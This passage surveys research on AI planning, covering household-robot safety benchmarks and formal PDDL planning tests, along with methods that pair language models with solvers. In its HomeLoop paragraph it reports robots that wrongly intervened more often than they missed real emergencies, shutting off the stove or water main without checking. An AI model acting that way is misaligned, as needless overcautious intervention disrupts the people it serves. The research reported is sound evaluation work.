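The model writes a complete plan, and a program then checks it in two phases. First, the program goes through the plan step by step, recording any precondition that doesn't hold and updating the state of the kitchen, including side effects that aren't in the plan. For example, raw meat contaminates any surface it touches, and the surface contaminates the next food. After the last step, the program checks the kitchen for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on.

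Here is a simplified version of the chicken and salad plan.

| Step | Preconditions hold | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Slice chicken on board | Yes | The board is contaminated |
| Cook chicken | Yes | The chicken is cooked |
| Slice vegetables on board | Yes | The vegetables are contaminated |
| Serve chicken and salad | Yes | – |
| Final inspection | – | **Latent failure: contaminated food** |

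In the published pseudocode, the program records an unmet precondition as a failure and continues the run, so one plan can contain several immediate failures and some latent ones.

### Results on 100 cooking tasks

Lu and colleagues tested six models on 100 dishes, such as custard yogurt toast and red velvet cupcakes. The first four columns of figures give the number of plans with each kind of failure. The last two are calculated from those by subtraction.

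| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | No blocked step | No blocked step, but a latent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 34 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 26 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 1 | 1 |

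Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 plans free of errors. GPT-5.4 had the most plans with latent failures, but 43 of those 56 also contained a step that could not run, so a real robot would have stopped or asked for help before the end. The last two columns better show whether a plan that runs is a good plan. Half of the GPT-5.4 and Gemini plans without a blocked step still had a latent failure. Claude had latent failures in 4 of 15 such plans, though with so few plans the difference could be due to chance.

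Claude averaged 1.06 latent failures per plan, of which 1.03 were irreversible. Only about half of GPT-5.4's latent failures were irreversible (0.55 of 1.11), and slightly less than half of Gemini's were (0.24 of 0.50). The paper's abstract describes most latent failures as irreversible, which is true of Claude but not of the other two models.

### What the models got wrong

The most common immediate failures were steps that violated the robot's physical limits, such as being able to hold only one object at a time. Some plans had the robot grab an egg while it was holding a bowl, even though the prompt stated the one-object rule, and others had it slice a lemon without first picking up the knife. Other failures came from steps that did not match the kitchen's current state, such as opening a fridge that was already open or pouring from an empty container.

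The most common cause of latent failures was contamination spread by contact. Models also left out precautions that recipes rarely mention, such as washing something first, which fits the reporting bias described earlier. Many plans ended as soon as the dish was ready, leaving the oven on or the fridge open.

One of GPT-5.4's plans contained two of these errors. The robot picked up raw bacon at step 14 and cooked it with an egg. At step 46 it picked up the bread without washing its hands, and it never turned off the stove.

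### Why feedback did not help

Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with other planning methods. ReAct and Inner Monologue are closed-loop, and the other methods in the table are open-loop.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Irreversible failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Examples of latent failures added | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 32% |
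| Draft, then one revision | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Simulating each step first | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |

ReAct removed nearly all immediate failures, because each one produced an error that GPT-5.4 could respond to. But latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. Slicing vegetables on a dirty board counts as a success, so the feedback didn't prompt the model to change anything. Lu and colleagues add that replanning introduces extra actions, each of which could contaminate something or leave an appliance on.

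Latent failures, which the robot could still have fixed, rose by 0.87 per plan and made up about three-quarters of the increase. Irreversible failures rose by only 0.21. The latent failures include appliances left on, so a routine check of the stove, oven and taps at the end of each plan might remove many of them, though it would not help with irreversible failures.

### Simulating each step before writing it

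The most successful method in the table, which Lu and colleagues call *counterfactual foresight simulation*, is a longer prompt. Before it commits to a step, the model has to work through several checks:

1. What is the robot holding, where is it, and what is open or switched on?
2. Do the step's preconditions hold?
3. What will the step change, and will the next step still be possible?
4. Does the step create a hygiene risk?
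5. At the end of the plan, is everything in a safe state?

If a check fails, the model revises the step. The model runs the simulation entirely in its own text, so this is still open-loop planning, and it costs about a twenty-fifth as much as ReAct. The share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54% for GPT-5.4 and from 11% to 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the new version of the bacon plan, the robot handled the bread and parmesan first, picked up the bacon at step 27 and turned off the stove at step 52.

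However, the models' reasoning settings changed along with the prompt. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the basic prompt and at high effort with the new one, and Claude used its reasoning mode only with the new prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning, but without a run of the basic prompt at high effort, it is unclear how much.

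The other four models kept the same settings, so their results are better evidence for the prompt itself.

| Model | Error-free plans, basic prompt | Error-free plans, simulating each step | Failures per plan, basic prompt | Failures per plan, simulating each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 26% | 6.54 | 2.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% | 2.47 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% | 6.15 | 5.44 |
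| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 6.53 | 5.30 |

All four made fewer errors per plan, but only DeepSeek improved nearly as much as GPT-5.4 and Claude. Gemini's average number of immediate failures fell, but the share of its plans with at least one such failure rose from 66% to 75%.

Lu and colleagues also tested parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. With only the instructions to track the kitchen's state, immediate failures fell to 0.69 per plan, while latent failures stayed at 1.13. With only the safety checks, latent failures halved to 0.55, while immediate failures barely changed, at 1.57. The paper does not report the reasoning effort for these two versions, but if it was the same for both, the difference in results must come from the wording. Tracking what was open, held or switched on did not reduce latent failures until the prompt also mentioned hygiene and safety.

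### Which rules the models had to guess

The basic prompt gave the models each action's preconditions and effects, as well as the starting state of every object. It included no instructions about washing hands, cleaning cutting boards or turning off appliances. The models therefore had the rules for avoiding immediate failures but had to rely on general knowledge to avoid latent ones. The simulation prompt included direct questions about several of these hazards, such as using a cutting board for raw meat and then for vegetables. Part of its benefit came from giving the models more information about what the checker tested for.

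This is a reasonable way to test a household robot, since few people would think to tell a cook to wash a board after cutting up chicken. But the test is fair only if a sensible cook would follow the unstated rules, and at least one is doubtful. In SIMMER, eggs start out "dirty", and Lu and colleagues count a failure to wash them before cracking as a missing precaution. The US Department of Agriculture advises consumers not to wash eggs, because the shell's pores can draw in the wash water and any bacteria in it. Egg processors in the United States have already washed the eggs that the department grades. A model that followed the department's advice would lose points. The published categories do not separate eggs from other neglected precautions, so it is unclear how much this rule affects the totals.

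The definition of an irreversible failure is also less strict than it sounds. The checker counts contaminated food as a failure only if the robot serves it without cooking it first, so vegetables from the dirty board would be acceptable in a stew. For a salad, the robot would have to throw them away and start again.

In other respects, the checker may be too lenient. Lu and colleagues give a cake without baking powder as an example of a latent failure, but the final inspection in their pseudocode doesn't test for missing ingredients or check whether the dish is the one requested. A plan counted as "error-free" because the checker found no errors could still produce a flat cake.

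### Safe and unsafe success in other simulated homes

A second benchmark, *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), does check whether a plan achieves its goal. It had nine models write complete plans for 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast, in scenes with an average of about 12 hazards. In one task, the robot has to microwave a slice of potato on a plate. A metal spoon is in the microwave, one of the plates is metal, and one of the potatoes has expired. The robot must also close the fridge and turn off the microwave when it finishes. Every task has at least one safe solution.

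For four of the models, the table shows the share of tasks in which each reached the goal, and the share in which it did so without triggering a hazard. The safety prompt added written guidelines and example plans that avoid hazards. For the last column, the model also reviewed and revised its plan before execution.

| Model | Goal reached, basic prompt | Goal reached safely, basic prompt | Goal reached safely, safety prompt | Goal reached safely, safety prompt and review |
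|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% | 35.8% | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 25.9% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.1% | 25.1% | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 16.5% | 41.6% | 44.9% |

With the basic prompt, 62% of the Gemini plans that reached the goal were unsafe, which supports the main finding from SIMMER. The models did much better when the prompt told them about hazards. Reviewing a plan made it safer but sometimes kept it from reaching the goal. With review, the share of tasks in which GPT-5-mini reached the goal fell from 79.8% to 60.9%, so fewer of its plans were both safe and successful.

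Farag and colleagues also tried ReAct in preliminary tests and found no significant improvement. They suggest that feedback added little because the prompt already described the whole scene.

Like SIMMER, the benchmark defines danger broadly. A plan that leaves a cabinet open counts as unsafe, just as one that puts metal in a microwave does. But Farag and colleagues also rated hazards by severity, and found that Claude and GPT-5-mini still triggered about 15% of those in the second-highest category.

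The models could usually recognise a hazard when asked about it. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of unsafe actions when given a single action and a description of the scene. At that accuracy, and if its errors were independent, it would identify all of 12 hazards about 91% of the time, yet only 37% of its plans from the basic prompt were free of hazards. The single-action prompt included a safety reminder that the basic planning prompt lacked.

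*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng et al., 2026) found a similar gap when models chose the next action in a simulated kitchen. Given an image and a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of hazards when asked to look for them, but corrected only 60.1% while carrying out a task. The test required the model to deal with a hazard immediately, so a model that planned to close the fridge a few steps later would fail.

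Step-by-step agents also finish tasks unsafely. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave agents new camera images after every action and a general reminder to consider hazards. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It completed 67.5% safely when the prompt instead listed the exact safety conditions for each task. Asking it to identify the risks itself before planning left safe completions at 33.8% and lowered overall completions to 53.8%. For GPT-4o, at least, the main difficulty was noticing the hazards, since it could avoid most of them once told what they were.

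### Newer models with the hygiene rules stated

The SIMMER results date from March 2026. *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer models on a harder contamination task. It gave them a record of everything a two-handed robot had touched so far and had them plan the rest of the task. The prompt included all the hygiene rules, and the models ran at high reasoning settings where these were available. Plans also had to stay within limits on time and supplies, so the robot could not simply wash its grippers after every step.

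DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash handled 90.7% of the 624 cases correctly, Gemini 3.6 Flash 89.7% and GPT-5.6-Sol 78.5%. In a few of these cases, the right answer was that no safe plan existed. The tasks differ from those in SIMMER, so the scores do not measure progress since March. But the scores do show that recent models can follow contamination through a series of contacts fairly reliably when they know the rules and have time to reason.

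The remaining errors can be serious. In one task, DeepSeek's plan put all the leftovers in the right places, but it had the robot pick up a protected food container with a gripper that had touched peanut residue on a shared handle. Chen and colleagues avoided such errors with a system in which GPT-5.6-Sol only interprets the request and a conventional constraint solver builds the plan. The system handled 94.4% of cases correctly, and none of the plans it submitted broke a rule.

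A robot can also be too cautious. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 23% of the safe actions in Farag and colleagues' test as unsafe. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a robot in a simulated house where a smoke alarm could mean a fire, a pan about to catch fire, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor. The best of six models, OpenAI's Astra, fully succeeded on 12 of the 20 tasks. Across all six, the robot failed by intervening wrongly more than twice as often as by missing a necessary intervention. Several models, including Astra, turned off the stove or the water main before looking at any camera images, even when nothing was wrong.

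## Tests of planning with the rules fully stated

A plan can fail because the model lacks facts about the environment, or because it has the facts but cannot put the steps in a working order. Household tests rarely separate these causes. Formal planning tests rule out missing facts by giving the model every action with its preconditions and effects, the complete starting state, and an exact goal.

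### PDDL and a three-block example

Researchers usually write these tests in PDDL, which splits a task into two files. The *domain file* contains the rules, which are the same for every task of that kind. The *problem file* lists the objects, starting state and goal of one task.

The best-known domain, Blocksworld, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Its rule for putting a block on the table looks like this:

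```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

Here `?ob` stands for any block. The hand must be holding the block before the action. Afterwards, the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty.

Suppose a blue block is on top of an orange one, a red block is beside them, and the goal is a tower with red on orange on blue. The problem file would contain:

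```
(:objects red orange blue)
(:init (arm-empty) (on blue orange) (on-table orange)
       (on-table red) (clear blue) (clear red))
(:goal (and (on orange blue) (on red orange)))
```

A program called VAL can check any plan for this task. It goes through the steps in order, checks whether each step's preconditions hold, updates the state, and tests whether the goal has been reached at the end. The table shows the same checks for a faulty plan, using the Blocksworld rules that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) wrote out for language models in *PlanBench*.

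| Step | What must be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack blue from orange | Blue is on orange and clear, hand empty | Runs |
| 2. Put down blue | Hand holds blue | Runs |
| 3. Pick up red | Red is on the table and clear, hand empty | Runs |
| 4. Stack red on orange | Hand holds red, orange is clear | Runs |
| 5. Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear, hand empty | **Fails: red is on top of orange** |

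Step 4 achieves half of the goal but blocks the other half. Moving orange onto blue before touching red solves the problem in six steps. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that many reported successes come from tasks where such conflicts are rare or easy to undo.

A plan is *valid* if it runs and reaches the goal, so VAL measures executability and correctness together, without human raters.

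### Early results and changed names

PlanBench's main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. GPT-3 solved six of them with one worked example in the prompt. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 210, or 35%, from an English description with no worked example. Most people who tried one of these problems solved it.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on *obfuscated* versions of the problems, which change the names but keep the structure. One version uses misleading words, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". Another uses random strings of letters and numbers. A conventional planner handles all versions identically, but GPT-4 solved only one problem with the misleading words and none with the random strings. Drew McDermott, one of the creators of PDDL, introduced such disguised problems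 into the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs did not depend on the names.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University, which ran these tests, reasoned that a system working from the stated rules would solve a disguised problem as often as the original. Because GPT-4's success rate collapsed on the disguised problems, the group inferred that it was pattern matching, mostly by adapting plans from its training text. They call this *approximate retrieval*.

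When the prompt explained what each disguised name stood for, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, although it could in principle have translated the names back and done as well as before. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems raised its score only to 122 out of 600. GPT-4 was also poor at checking answers. Its score on a graph-colouring puzzle fell when it reviewed its own solutions, because it rejected some correct ones.

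The group also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure. A language model uses the same amount of computation for each token however hard the problem is, but searching for a plan takes longer on harder problems.

The evidence that names affected GPT-4's performance is strong, but it does not show that GPT-4 did no reasoning when the names were familiar. Meaningful names could help a system keep track of which block is where, as they help people. People were tested only on the ordinary version, so the comparison doesn't show how many would solve a problem about "feasting" on blocks. The argument about computation also applies less well to a model that can write out its reasoning, since it can write more for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that such reasoning amounts to changing the prompt or the training.

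Some researchers disagreed with the group while these results were still current. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, trained language models on solved problems and found that adding reasoning steps made more plans executable without making more of them valid, an improvement that counting only valid plans would have missed. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, reported that a better prompting method beat human baselines without an external checker.

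### o1-preview in 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did far better on the same 600 problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within about a week of its release and reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024).

| Version of the problems | GPT-4, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 210 (35%) | 587 (97.8%) |
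| Misleading words | 1 (0.2%) | 317 (52.8%) |
| Random strings | 0 | 224 (37.3%) |

The last row is not an exact comparison, because o1-preview received new random strings and a prompt in PDDL instead of English. But retrieval of familiar plans does not easily explain how it solved 224 problems with meaningless names. Kambhampati's group accepted that o1 was different, calling it an "approximate reasoner" and putting it in a separate class of "large reasoning models".

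*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, reports clear limits to o1-preview's planning. Even with ordinary names, the model solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. The group also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model correctly identified 27 as unsolvable but wrote a full plan for 54.

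o1-preview cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 problems on the ordinary version in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the most demanding of these tests in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps.

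Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no access to tools, so it could not run a planning program or write its own. VAL checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planners, including two winners of the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

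| System | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners, when the tasks used ordinary names, but three fewer when they used random names. Renaming reduced the number of tasks Gemini solved by only 5.7%, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1.

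Some valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of steps right would complete a 200-step plan only about 13% of the time, so these models must have been more reliable than that on the tasks they solved. Many long plans repeat a simple routine, though. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. This wastes moves, but the test accepted any valid plan.

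The results vary a great deal by domain. The last column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the domain despite the random names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
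| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

Gemini's overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where solutions follow a repetitive pattern. In the other six domains combined, it solved 156 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Small differences within a domain could be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt. In Transport, Gemini even did better with random names than with ordinary ones.

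A model might recognise a familiar domain even after its names are replaced with random ones, and could then draw on strategies from its training text. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this by reading Gemini's reasoning. It consistently identified four domains from their structure alone, recognising Sokoban, for instance, from objects being pushed around a grid. It never identified the other four, yet renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved in them by only seven, the same drop as in the four it recognised. Recognition therefore cannot explain most of Gemini's success with random names.

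Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The old argument assumed a fixed amount of computation per token, but a reasoning model can do more computation by producing more tokens.

Language models still need far more computing resources than a conventional planner, which often solves a task in seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solve as many tasks.

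Conventional planners also have an advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible, because some can prove that no shorter plan exists. Language models cannot guarantee this, though *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest plan for Blocksworld problems on which LAMA's plans were longer. LAMA is usually used to find a good plan quickly, so this comparison does not include planners designed to find the shortest one.

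Recent models vary widely in how well they solve PlanBench's disguised Blocksworld problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested models on 600 of them. GLM-5 solved 82%, Claude 4.6 60.5% and GPT-5.2 6.2%. Part of this spread may come from how much each model reasoned before answering.

### What the results change for household plans

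Corrêa and colleagues' results refute the general claim that language models cannot plan without outside help, but they do not show that the claim was wrong about the models it was first based on. GPT-4.1, which lacks the kind of reasoning training o1 had, solved only 20 of the 360 tasks, and none when the names were random.

GPT-3 probably had both problems in the 2022 household experiment. It had no information about the house, and the fact that it solved only six Blocksworld problems suggests it would have struggled to order the steps even with complete rules. If a short household plan from a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro fails, it is much less likely to be because the model can't order the steps.

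A household request rarely comes with the information these tests supply. Before VAL could check a plan for "make breakfast", someone would have to turn the request into an exact final state, deciding whether toast is enough, who is eating and whether the pan has to be clean afterwards. They would also have to write down every relevant rule, including that raw meat contaminates a cutting board and that a hot stove should not be left on. SIMMER's designers did this for a simulated kitchen, and their final inspection still did not test for missing ingredients.

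When a conventional planner cannot solve a problem, it normally returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a plan that looks finished but is wrong. The plan checker VAL catches such errors in a formal test, but there is no equivalent for plans carried out in a kitchen.

### Writing the problem for a solver

Instead of planning, a language model can write the PDDL and leave the search to a conventional planner, or *solver*. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, did this with GPT-4:

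1. A person supplies the domain file and one example of a problem description with its PDDL version.
2. GPT-4 turns the new description into a problem file.
3. Fast Downward searches for a plan.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

One test compared GPT-4 planning by itself with GPT-4 writing a problem file for a solver, on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. With an example in the prompt, GPT-4 alone produced valid plans for 24 of the 140 tasks, and the solver method produced valid plans for 97. Without an example problem file, the solver method solved none of the tasks. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented the term "empty" for the robot's free hand and left out the fact that a block was on the table.

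Liu and colleagues also had a robot tidy a home by taking a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throwing away a soup can that was on a side table along the way. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a total travel cost of 31. In the solver's plan, the robot put the bottle down at the side table, threw away the can, picked the bottle up again and continued to the pantry, at a cost of 22.

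Kambhampati and colleagues object that this reduces the language model to a translator and limits it to problems that the solver's notation can express. They propose a loop called *LLM-Modulo*, in which the model generates a complete plan and a set of critics checks it. Some critics are programs like VAL that check firm requirements. Others, which may be language models, assess qualities such as style. Software combines the problems they find into a new prompt, and the loop continues until a plan meets every firm requirement or the attempts run out.

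With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 when the names were misleading. A critic can reject bad plans, but it cannot help much if the model never suggests a good one. This feedback loop can cover requirements that are awkward to write in PDDL, such as a varied choice of tourist attractions, but somebody has to create a critic for each one.

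Whether a solver still helps depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models write the two PDDL files and repair them using the solver's error messages. The table shows the share of PlanBench tasks solved in a later version of the paper, which used newer models.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with solver |
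|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The solver made a large difference for GPT-5.4 and almost none for Gemini 3 Flash. On hard Sokoban puzzles, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. The scores are approximate because GPT-5-mini, rather than VAL, judged the plans. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the score for a set of tasks varied by up to 10 percentage points.

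### Valid plans for the wrong problem

A solver guarantees only that its plan is right for the files it received. Suppose the problem file for the three blocks wrongly puts blue on the table and lists orange as clear. The solver will plan to pick up orange, stack it on blue and then stack red on top. VAL will accept the plan because it checks against the same file, but the real hand won't be able to pick up orange because the blue block is in the way. If the file instead leaves "red on orange" out of the goal, the plan will run without errors but build only part of the tower.

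Other mistakes are easier to notice because the solver rejects a file with a syntax error and finds no plan if the file lacks a necessary fact. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery task in which the model left out a road between two places, so the truck could not move. Before fine-tuning, about 76% of the files that Llama 3.1 8B wrote had valid syntax, but the solver found a plan for fewer than one in ten of those. Errors that make a problem easier, by removing an obstacle, a precondition or part of the goal, are the dangerous ones because the solver still returns a plan.

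*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running the final plans in separate simulators with the correct rules. Its system writes both files from a description that names the actions but not their preconditions and effects. It can call a syntax checker, a solver and a second language model that compares the plan with the original description. The table gives results for this system and two earlier translation methods, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, on 106 problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

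| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed in the simulator | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Direct planning | – | – | 27 | 79 |

In one domain, a robot arm has to sort coloured rings on pegs. The description does not state that a ring can't come off while another is on top of it, and models often left this restriction out of their rules. The solver then pulled rings out from the bottom of a stack. The plan reviewer could flag this as physically impossible, and PDDLCoder solved 93% of these problems with the reviewer and 40% without it. DeepSeek solved 97% by planning directly, so on this task it did slightly better by applying its everyday knowledge to the plan than by writing that knowledge down as rules.

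The formal rules can also lack terms that a request uses. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested Fast Downward on 134 household tasks from AlfWorld. The planner solved all 59 tasks whose goals used only terms in the rules and none of the other 75, which involved heating, cooling or cleaning something. EvoPlan's own method, which uses the open model Qwen3-32B, solved 98.5% of the 134 tasks.

Another approach is to have a language model audit the problem file before the solver uses it. The audit prompt in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) includes an instruction to reject files that are formally valid but appear to solve a weaker problem than the one described. Such an audit can miss errors, and it cannot settle what an ambiguous request means. In a trip-planning benchmark that La Malfa and colleagues examined, the reference answers count a travel day as time spent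 in both cities, but GPT-5 counted it only towards the departure city. A solver could produce a valid itinerary under either interpretation, but the traveller might still arrive a day late.
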